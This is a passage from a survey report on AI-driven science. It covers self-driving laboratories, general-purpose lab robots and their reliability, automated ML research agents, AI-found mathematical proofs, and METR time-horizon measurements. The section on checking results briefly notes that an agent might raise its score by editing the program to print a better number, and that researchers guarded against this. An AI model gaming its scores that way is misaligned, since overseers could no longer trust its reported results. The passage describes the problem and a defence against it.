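| Round | Mixtures tested | What people did for this round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,502 | Gave the model no data; replaced stock solutions that dispensed badly |
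| 2 | 1,656 | Returned the first results |
| 3 | 3,586 | Bought some of the extra ingredients the model had suggested |
| 4 | 3,211 | Improved the lysate and DNA; gave the model web access, analysis software and the paper describing the previous record |
| 5 | 4,244 | Made no major change |
| 6 | 7,809 | Graded designs against criteria written by experts |

The paper's total for the six rounds is 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, slightly more than the sum of the rows. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The work took six months.

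The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698. The previous record mixture cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams of protein per litre, while the new one cost about $1,283 and yielded 3.04 grams. The cheaper mixture and the higher yield contributed about equally to the reduction.

It is less clear how much of this was due to GPT-5. Lysate and DNA make up most of the cost, and using less of them accounts for about $330 of the $390 saved per litre, by the paper's figures. But Ginkgo's protocol fixed the amounts of both for every reaction, so the model did not choose to use less. The model did find mixtures that yielded more protein from less lysate, but the largest improvement came in round 4, when better lysate, better DNA, new software and the record-holders' paper all arrived together. The record was also a published figure from another laboratory,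 whose lysate may have differed.

GPT-5's early notes are better evidence of its ability in chemistry. Before it had seen the record-holders' paper, it suggested several of the cheap ingredients that the record depended on, such as ribose and nucleoside monophosphates, the simpler building blocks of RNA.

Only two of the 480 plates had basic design faults. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose. This rate covers only designs that had passed the checking program, and the team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail.

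Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the lysate, loaded and unloaded the machines, and ran the best mixtures again by hand in small tubes. The $422 figure comes from those tubes. In the robots' own plates, where less oxygen reaches the liquid, the same mixture produced only a tenth as much protein. The team tried another of its best mixtures on twelve other proteins, and it produced six of them in amounts large enough to see clearly with a standard test. OpenAI lists the focus on a single protein and the need for experienced operators among the limitations.

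### Google's two halves of a laboratory

In October 2026, Google published two studies of AI agents in biology. In one, agents designed molecules and people did the bench work. In the other, agents ran a robot that handled only food dye and water.

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents based on Google's Gemini models to design aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and stick to a particular protein. The agents designed around 1,000 strands per round. A supplier made the strands, researchers mixed them with protein-coated beads and sequenced what stuck, and the agents analysed the raw counts. A round took about ten days and cost roughly $3 per strand. The targets were thrombin, a clotting protein with several known aptamers, and myoglobin, a muscle protein. None of four published aptamers stuck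 to myoglobin in this test.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New thrombin designs that bound | 0% | 26% | 42% |
| New myoglobin designs that bound | 10% | 4% | 34% |
| Myoglobin binders that bound nothing else | 75% | 19% | 72% |

The drop in round 2 is the most informative result. The agents had put many of their designs into a compact fold called a G-quadruplex, which is common among published aptamers. When the researchers also tested the strands on other proteins and on bare beads, most of the apparent myoglobin binders stuck to those as well. An agent traced 97% of these nonspecific binders to the G-quadruplex fold, and the next round mostly used other shapes. Unlike the language-model agents in the shuffled-data experiment mentioned earlier, which made little use of their results, these agents evidently did use them, because they gave up a design that is favoured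 in the literature.

Computation could not have replaced the bench work. Cutts and colleagues tried twelve scores from existing prediction programs on the last myoglobin library, and ten did about as well as a coin toss or worse. The other two were moderately useful, but they measured how cleanly a strand folds and contained no information about the protein. Computation was a much poorer substitute for testing here than in predicting battery life.

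The molecules are not as good as the numbers suggest. The team tested eight thrombin designs individually. Four were based on published aptamers and bound fairly tightly. Of the four entirely new designs, two bound weakly and two barely bound at all. Nobody tested the myoglobin binders individually. The first round also used a different AI system from the later two, so the early gain on thrombin can't be attributed to learning from data alone.

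*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERID, software that tracks every liquid, tip and plate on a pipetting robot. Before the robot moves, VERID simulates an AI agent's instructions and rejects impossible ones. It stopped an agent from lowering eight pipette tips, which span 72 millimetres, into a trough 71.2 millimetres long.

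Some faults did not show up in simulation. In one case, an agent had to dilute dyes twofold at each step, but the measured factor was often only 1.4 or 1.5. The agent attributed this to poor mixing. The human operator watched the video and saw that the pipette tips were drawing up dense dye from the bottom of the wells, and that some tips were pressed against the bottom and partly blocked. The agent then raised the tips and changed the mixing, which brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

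In another run, the agent itself found out why one of the eight pipette channels seemed to deliver too little dye. When it changed which seven channels mixed the stock beforehand, the apparent fault moved to the channel now left out. That channel seemed low only because the other seven had carried over extra dye on the inside of their tips.

Google Research's announcement of the work, *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, mentions single-digit nanomolar binders for cancer targets, which would bind more tightly than the best thrombin aptamer, at about 25 nanomolar. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that Google cautions that the system is a research prototype. Researchers still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot.

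### A furnace line in Nottingham

Two robot arms, a liquid dispenser and a furnace at the University of Nottingham prepare ceramics that might shield jet-engine parts from heat, as Attwood (2026) describes in *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*. The robots mix a solution, carry it to the furnace, let it cool in a controlled way and take out the product. Software suggests compositions based on earlier results, and the team has prepared candidates with a crystal structure called pyrochlore.

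The hard part was getting the robots to work reliably across stages as different as measuring liquids and handling hot samples, which is a practical example of King's integration problem. The candidate coatings are still a long way from use on an engine.

### Who did which step

| Case | Question set by | Experiment chosen by | Carried out by | Result interpreted by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
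| A-Lab, 2023 | People | Software | Robots; people loaded, cleaned and refilled | Software | People, refitting X-ray patterns |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | People | GPT-5, within a fixed protocol | Robots; people prepared and loaded materials | GPT-5 | People, repeating the best mixtures |
| Google, aptamers | People | AI agents | People | AI agents | People, testing eight designs singly |
| Google, dye tests | People | AI agents | Robot | AI agents, once corrected by an operator | People and a separate instrument |
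| Nottingham | People | Software and people | Robots | Software and people | No separate check described |

Software chose the experiments in every case and usually made the first interpretation of the results. People always set the question, did nearly all the checking, and dealt with unexpected physical faults.

These human steps hold back research more if the time they take grows with the number of experiments. Choosing a goal takes about as long for 50 samples as for 5,000, and writing a protocol is also mostly a one-off task. Loading and cleaning do take longer with more experiments, but they are cheap. Smith and colleagues report that materials, not staff, dominate the cost of an automated laboratory. Better robots could also take over the handling.

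The need for repairs also grows with the number of laboratories. Over a year and a half, A-Lab's stations had an average fault rate of 3.9%. If that means faults per sample, the 17-day campaign would have had about 14, or nearly one a day. A student can handle that for one laboratory but not for a hundred. Such problems can occur even when the instructions are valid. According to R&D World, a language-model system called AutoLabs could reliably load its instructions onto the hardware for four of five test experiments, but the physical robot could fully carry out only two.

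Checking results may be the tighter limit. A-Lab reported 40 successes that an expert later had to check, or between two and three per day of operation. If each check took half a day (an invented figure), a single laboratory would occupy slightly more than one full-time expert, and one ten times as fast would need about a dozen. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, names how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. Machines could do more of the checking. Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to the X-ray measurements, so that a mistake in one method would show up in another.

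### Successes reported by their builders

All these laboratories' results were reported by the people who built them, including, in two cases, companies that sell AI models or laboratory automation. Builders have little reason to write up a campaign that found nothing, so the published cases are probably better than typical. A-Lab's claims shrank after outsiders examined the data, which the team deserves credit for publishing. Closer scrutiny would probably weaken at least one other case. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in biomedicine the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is "still often anecdotal".

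The lack of comparison groups is easier to fix. Cutts and colleagues included 53 random DNA strands, none of which bound, so chance does not explain their results. But a simpler search program, or the same agents without feedback, might have done as well. Cutts and colleagues call for both comparisons, with equal budgets. At $3 a strand, adding 1,000 designs to each round would cost about $3,000 per round.

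## Demonstrations of general-purpose robots for laboratory work

The robots in these laboratories can do only the tasks engineers have set them up to do. People do the rest, including carrying samples between instruments, loading the machines and dealing with faults. At A-Lab, a student gets a message when something jams at night.

DeepTech深科技's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室* (2026) reports that when a new question requires adding an instrument to an automated laboratory, an engineer usually has to learn how to control it, write the software, plan the robot's path and go through several rounds of testing. Even moving a machine can disrupt a procedure that used to work. The engineering is worthwhile if the laboratory repeats one procedure thousands of times, but research often changes direction after a few dozen experiments. It is then cheaper to have a person do the work, since a person can open an unfamiliar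 drawer without any programming.

People could switch a single general-purpose robot from one task to another by instructing it. It could use instruments built for human hands and would need little new engineering for each protocol. It would not speed up physical steps such as heating a furnace, but the number of laboratories could grow without a matching increase in technicians and automation engineers.

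### From programmed movements to instructions

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known forerunner built at the University of Liverpool, a robot arm on a wheeled base that drove between instruments in an ordinary laboratory. Over eight days, it carried out 688 experiments in search of a mixture that would use light to produce hydrogen from water. Software chose the mixtures, and the best was six times as active as the first ones. The robot navigated by laser scanning and touch, and repeated movements that its builders had programmed, so each new task required new programming.

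Researchers now have two main ways to replace that programming. One is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements. It learns these movements largely from recordings of people steering robots. The other is to have a general language model write control code, run it, check the result and revise the code.

Google DeepMind took the first route with Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model it introduced in November (Parada, 2026). The model ran on Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of a bin and put them into containers in the order the production line needed, with a success rate of 96%. A second model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

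The reliability of the 96% figure is hard to judge because, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be only about 95% to 97%. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports that Apptronik's chief executive also said the model improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and lost little performance when it moved to the real line. A few weeks is short by the standards of factory automation, but much slower than switching tasks by instruction.

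Results on other tasks vary widely. In the table, figures for the new model come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), and figures for its predecessor come from humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| Task | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting car parts | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 96% |
| Closing a toolbox | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% |
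| Precise insertion, with a gripper | Gemini Robotics 2 | 89.6% |
| Taking down a hanging cup | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% |
| General picking and placing, with a gripper | Gemini Robotics 2 | 74.2% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% |
| Screwing in a bulb, with a five-fingered hand | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% |

The older model never managed to close the toolbox or sweep up the rubbish, so progress has been fast. Simple grippers did better than humanlike hands in most of the earlier tests, which is promising for laboratories, where much of the work is gripping standard plates and vials.

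Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested in simulation whether language models can control a robot by writing code. Each model controlled a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. It had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, from which it could keep only its own notes and code, and then ten scored attempts at each task in rooms it had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and the next two models in 43 and 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, which account for 30 of its successes. Putting a dish in a rack is closer to loading a laboratory instrument than playing the piano is, but across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. No model put any laundry into the washing machine.

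The AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot.

These abilities are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five robot benchmarks on which the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then reached 43% by November. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. But most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow.

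### Trials at the bench

Laboratory work is difficult for robots. *Pipette* (2026), which introduces a simulator for biology laboratories, cites transparent containers, small targets, cramped spaces and the high cost of collecting real training data. In another simulation, *LabVLA* (2026) reports an average success rate of 71.1% on six tasks, including pressing a button, opening an equipment door and carrying a beaker. The rate was 70.0% under unfamiliar conditions. Pouring a liquid was the hardest task.

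Trials on physical benches are fewer and smaller. In *WetRobo*, Oikawa, Endo and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a robot arm, cameras, some basic code and plain instructions such as "Open the incubator door." The model succeeded in four of five combinations of task and laboratory, each time after a series of attempts. It lifted the lid of a Petri dish in one laboratory, removed a bottle cap in two, and opened the incubator in one of two. In the fifth case, it could not align the arm reliably and stopped before touching the incubator door.

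Oikawa and colleagues also used the bottle cap to compare the language model with a vision-language-action model, which they trained on 25 demonstrations from the first laboratory. The trained model could remove the cap there but not in the second laboratory, which had a different gripper, lighting and camera arrangement. The language model handled both laboratories by writing a different program for each, taking 62 minutes in one and 49 in the other to achieve its first successful grasp. The software can reuse what it has learned, however. After learning to open the incubator, it did so again in under three and a half minutes.

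A group led from the University of Toronto has gone furthest towards a complete experiment. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that is given a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and a list of its devices. Software agents build a three-dimensional computer model of the room, including its moving doors and drawers, and use it to plan the robot's movements. This model of the room is never exact, so for delicate steps the real arm explores with cameras and force sensors until it finds a method that works. The software then saves the method as an ordinary program, which runs without the language model unless something unexpected happens.

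The system used this approach to make cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow. A specialised pipetting machine followed 236 commands to mix the ingredients in a 96-well plate. A robot arm then went through 19 stages to carry the plate to a sealing machine, change its grip and put the plate into a measuring instrument. The instrument kept the plate warm and measured the glow for eight hours. In a separate test, the arm learned to open the spring-loaded drawer of a chemical analyser designed for manual use and load a plate with less than a millimetre to spare. When a stirring device lacked a suitable vial holder, the software designed one, printed it in plastic and had an arm install it.

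This is good evidence that software can take over some of the engineering work that fixed automation leaves to people. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because a completed experiment does not show how often the same procedure would fail. People prepared the stock solutions by hand, approved the plan and supervised the physical trials. On another platform, an operator had to help work out how far to lower a needle because the cameras could not show it. The software agents sometimes got stuck in disagreements until a person stepped in. Bai and colleagues say their next step is to measure whether the system improves with experience and needs less human help.

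### Why 96% is not enough

If a robot completes each of n steps with probability p, and a failure at one step does not affect the others, it completes all n with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 44% | 2% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A robot that seems dependable in a short video can therefore fail more than half the time on a protocol of moderate length. For the six simulated tasks in *LabVLA*, an average success rate of 71.1% would mean at most a 13% chance of completing all six in a row. The same reasoning supports the division of labour in Toronto, where a machine built for pipetting handles the 236 pipetting commands. At 96% per command, a general-purpose arm would complete them all about once in 15,000 tries.

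These figures assume that the first failure ends the run. People fumble too, but they usually notice and try again. If c is the share of failures that the robot both notices and can undo, then allowing one retry raises the chance of completing a step to

p′ = p + (1 − p) · c · p

With p = 96%, the results are as follows.

| Failures noticed and undone (c) | Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
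|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 44% | 2% |
| Half | 97.9% | 66% | 12% |
| Nine in ten | 99.5% | 90% | 58% |
| All | 99.8% | 97% | 85% |

Retrying therefore raises the chance of completing a 20-step protocol nearly as much as making the robot forty times less likely to fail. It adds little time, since a 20-step run would need fewer than one extra attempt on average. If the robot detects only half its failures, allowing more retries hardly helps, and the chance of completing 20 steps would stay at 66% even with unlimited retries.

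Robots need sensors as well as intelligence to notice failures. In the bottle-cap trial, the robot closed its jaws on nothing three times. The software detected this because the jaws closed as far as it had commanded and met almost no resistance. It then changed the angle of the arm, and the next grasp held. Repeating the same movement would probably have failed again, so the formula is too optimistic when failures share a cause. In Toronto, some devices failed without reporting an error, and the software had no way to detect the problem. *LabRobFail* (2026) trains a model to diagnose robots' mistakes in a chemistry laboratory from images and suggest corrections, some of which software can translate directly into movements.

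Some failures can't be undone, such as spilling the only sample, while others spoil the experiment even though the robot completes its task. Xu and colleagues distinguish the conditions specified in software from those the robot produces, and warn that handling objects successfully does not show that a measurement is valid. For example, the robot in Google's dye tests finished its movements but diluted the dye too little. A retry rule that checked only whether the plate had arrived would have missed this error.

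### What the demonstrations leave open

Oikawa and colleagues' two laboratories used the same models of bottle and incubator, so even the successful transfer did not test the kit on equipment its designers had never seen. The Toronto system did learn to use an unfamiliar drawer, but it is unknown whether it could learn to use most of the instruments in a chemistry building. It transported samples between workstations only in simulation.

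Delicate and hazardous materials make learning by trial and error riskier. The Petri lid sometimes slipped after the robot lifted it, and nobody tried having the robot carry the dish itself. In Toronto, people mixed the toxic cadmium solution in a fume hood. Checking for collisions in a computer model can protect the glassware, but it does not cover chemical hazards. Bai and colleagues cite tests in which language models carried out unsafe instructions on real robots. They therefore put speed limits and emergency stops into the control system, so that these work even if the model does not refuse an unsafe instruction.

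It is also unclear whether robots are cheaper than technicians. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, found that GPT-6 Astra picked the right object in 90% of attempts on a real two-armed robot, compared with 30% for conventional control software, at about $5 per attempt. If a technician costs $40 an hour (an invented figure), $5 buys seven and a half minutes of work, ample time to load several plates. Saving successful movements as ordinary programs would avoid most of this expense. The cost would then depend mainly on how many hours the robot runs. A $100,000 robot that lasts five years costs about $3 an hour if it runs for 6,000 hours a year, but $20 an hour if it runs for only 1,000, before repairs and supervision.

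To work that many hours, a robot would have to run for weeks without help. At 200 handling steps a day, it would perform 5,600 steps in four weeks. To have an even chance of finishing them without a failure that needs a person, it could have only about one such failure per 8,000 steps, a success rate of 99.99% after retries. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot is this reliable would take about 24,000 steps without such a failure, or about four months of continuous work, whereas the simulated humanoid had ten scored attempts at each task.

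## Tests of AI on research done entirely by computer

Research in mathematics, theoretical physics and much of machine learning consists almost entirely of thinking and computing, so the idea production function has no physical task that could become a bottleneck. These fields therefore offer the best chance of seeing full automation, and of finding out which kinds of thinking AI still does badly.

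### The loop without a laboratory

An AI research agent is a language model that can run programs and read their output. It works in much the same loop as a self-driving laboratory. The agent proposes a change, writes and runs the code, receives a score and uses it to decide what to propose next.

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this loop to training recipes, the programs that control how a neural network learns from data. They gave the agents three public recipes to improve.

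| Task | Goal | Trials | Start | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Predict text well with a model that fits in 16 megabytes and trains in ten minutes | 900 | 1.0810 (lower is better) | 1.0722, a 0.81% reduction |
| NanoChat-D12 | Train a small language model to a high test score in a fixed time | 200 | 0.1618 (higher is better) | 0.2244, a 38.7% gain |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Train an image classifier to 96% accuracy quickly | 97 | 26.4 seconds | 25.1 seconds, a 4.59% reduction |

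People set up the tasks, but after that they did not choose trials, edit recipes or repair failed runs. Each agent specialised in one part of the recipe, such as the data or the network's design, and read a shared record of earlier trials before proposing its own. Of the 1,197 trials, 45 improved on the best result so far and 592 ran properly without improving on it. The other 560 crashed or broke a limit on file size, time or accuracy.

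Many of the failed trials helped later ones. In Parameter Golf, one change improved the score but made the file 2,056 bytes too large. In a later trial, an agent freed the space elsewhere and kept the change. In NanoChat-D12, an agent noticed that part of the network was running on slow code. Replacing that code saved time, which later trials used to train on more text. When Ning and colleagues hid the record of earlier trials, 200 trials of Parameter Golf produced three improvements instead of 16. The share of trials that ran out of evaluation time rose from 19% to 62%, because the agents kept repeating a mistake they would have seen in the record.

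The 38.7% gain probably owes a lot to the slow code in the starting recipe. The starting score also came from a single run, so luck may have contributed. In Parameter Golf, the agents started from a leading public entry and gained less than 1% in 900 trials. The agents combined existing techniques, and Ning and colleagues found nothing as original as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

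The loop was fast, however. Ten agents together completed 18 trials an hour, so 900 trials would take about 50 hours. The Berkeley glovebox would need more than four months to process 900 samples. Ten agents were only eight times as fast as one because they shared the same processors, a small example of how computing power can limit AI research.

### Proofs and calculations

In mathematics, the finished proof is the product, so there is no need for a factory or regulatory approval. A computer can also check the proof if a person or program writes it in a formal language such as Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a gap or a wrong sign makes it fail. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

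OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that most problems got a single prompt. On October 6, the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, about 9% of those tried. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, gives OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

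OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians. OpenAI warned that results without such code might contain errors.

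Ten days after that release, a research version of Anthropic's Claude model solved a famous problem in theoretical computer science. The input to 3-SAT is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, each of the form "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies them all. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ choices. Better algorithms don't need to try them all, but the running time of every known one still grew like cⁿ for some c above 1. About 25 years earlier, computer scientists had conjectured, in the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that no algorithm could avoid this kind of growth.

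Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis. The notation 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any c above 1, the algorithm takes less than cⁿ time once n is large enough. The model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, using 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The proof also exists in Lean and was verified before anyone fully understood it. The website that hosts the paper labels it as mainly AI-written and records that people understand "some parts" of it. An internal OpenAI model independently proved a similar result.

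This is close to full automation. People posed the question and helped with the writing, but a machine did everything in between. An earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, shows in more detail how such work proceeds. According to Anthropic, a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The staff member told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs and ran thousands of numerical checks. That attempt did not prove the hypothesis, but it produced a new lower bound on a related quantity.

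Most of the human input was encouragement such as "keep going". This encouragement still mattered, because the first session had ended without a result. Claude then had other copies of itself look for counterexamples, search 54 papers for an earlier version of the result, and prove it again from scratch. It also recommended that a human number theorist examine the work, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians did.

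Calculations in physics are harder to check by machine, but their answers can be compared with known ones. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Graders first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions. With only 50 problems, the true success rate on similar calculations could be as low as about 90%, which would still be remarkable at that price. The problems were all well defined, though, so the test didn't measure whether the model can turn a vague physical question into a calculation.

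### Why cheap, certain checking matters

An AI system can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time, as long as a computer can pick out the successes. If one attempt in ten succeeds and an expert needs half a day to check each, the expert spends an average of five days checking for every correct result, however cheap the attempts are. A proof checker removes nearly all of that work.

The certainty of a check matters as much as its cost. If a checker accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct depends on how often the AI answers correctly.

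| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Accepted answers that are correct, if 1 attempt in 10 succeeds | If 1 attempt in 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 17% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

A checker that is wrong 5% of the time would be tolerable for fairly easy problems. For hard ones, five of every six answers it accepted would be false, and people would have to recheck them all. Lean avoids this because its error rate is practically zero. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), published before the company's models routinely produced Lean proofs, acknowledged that it was hard to tell without experts whether their attempts at ten research problems were correct. By August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model had found ten new results for roughly $2,000 worth of tokens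 in total and then written a Lean proof of each.

Quick, conclusive checks also help in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and learns from those that score well, so every attempt needs a score. A program can supply millions of scores for code and mathematics, which is a large part of why AI improved first in the fields where its results are easiest to verify.

Scores in machine-learning research are also easy to obtain, but they are less reliable because an agent may find a way to raise the score without improving the recipe, for example by changing the program to print a better number. Ning and colleagues therefore kept the measuring software where the agents could not edit it, and timed the programs from outside. Even without such tampering, a score may be only a proxy. A recipe that is best after ten minutes of training may not be best after three months,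 and checking the longer run takes far more time and computing.

### How long a task AI can finish

Most computational research has no equivalent of Lean, so evaluators have to build tests with clear criteria. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the main results of 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. With help from the papers' authors, they broke the work into 8,316 separately graded items, which covered whether the code was right, ran and produced matching results. Another language model graded the attempts, since a person would need tens of hours for each one.

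The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were working towards doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1 model. The agents did well in the first hours but then made little progress, while the people kept improving.

These scores are now history. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish. It times skilled people on each task, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the form

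chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold per year.

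A horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model works reliably for 27 hours. If k were 1, an illustrative value chosen for convenience, the model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person nearly seven hours, 90% of those that take three hours, and 99% of those that take about 16 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, so the last figure is especially uncertain.

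The rate at which AI time horizons are growing is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The latest figure could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

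Models do worse on real work, which is a bigger problem. Agents inside OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). With a 27-hour horizon and the curve above, we would expect about 90%. Results also vary by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

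Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, at an 80% success rate. These ratios are partly due to the extrapolation, since they do not use horizons that METR measured directly. Other evidence points the same way, though. METR found that performance drops substantially when the whole piece of work is judged instead of just an automatic test. When the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models its own staff's tasks, none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

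A likely explanation is that benchmark tasks have to be self-contained so that evaluators can score them fairly. Real tasks depend on what a colleague meant, how the rest of the code works and what the result is for, so a program can pass its tests and still be useless to the team that needs it.

### Important questions, vague goals and slow feedback

METR also tested models on tasks that have no automatic score. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. The gap may be temporary, but progress is harder to measure when people must judge every answer and may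 disagree.

Designing a useful test is similar to choosing a research question. A good question has to be answerable, and the answer has to matter to someone. King thinks people are still better at telling important questions from those that are merely answerable. The mathematical successes hardly test this ability, because mathematicians had already decided that 3-SAT was important, and OpenAI's model started from a list of problems. King also considers inventing concepts that a system's designers did not supply an unsolved problem, though programs such as AM and EURISKO attempted it as early as the 1970s and 1980s.

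It may also take years to find out whether a research direction was a good one. An agent working alone on Parameter Golf finished about 2.3 trials an hour, or roughly 1,600 a month, and each could build on the last. A six-day battery test allows only five rounds a month. A research programme that takes three years to succeed or fail gives a researcher, human or AI, almost nothing to learn from. People partly make up for this by learning from other people's careers. AI could learn from the written record of those careers too, but it would get few trials of its own.

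In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Partial automation can already speed up this work considerably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment by METR which found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before (with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because of AI. Models of explosive growth also include this feedback, in which AI speeds up its own development. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence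 that METR found most informative.

### Hypotheses that people tested at the bench

Analysing laboratory data is also computer work, even when producing the data is not. In the 1960s, Stanford's DENDRAL program used rules that chemists supplied to work out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. Its successor, Meta-DENDRAL, learned such rules from examples. Today's neural networks also learn from examples, but use far more data. A-Lab's software, for example, uses them to identify crystals from X-ray patterns.

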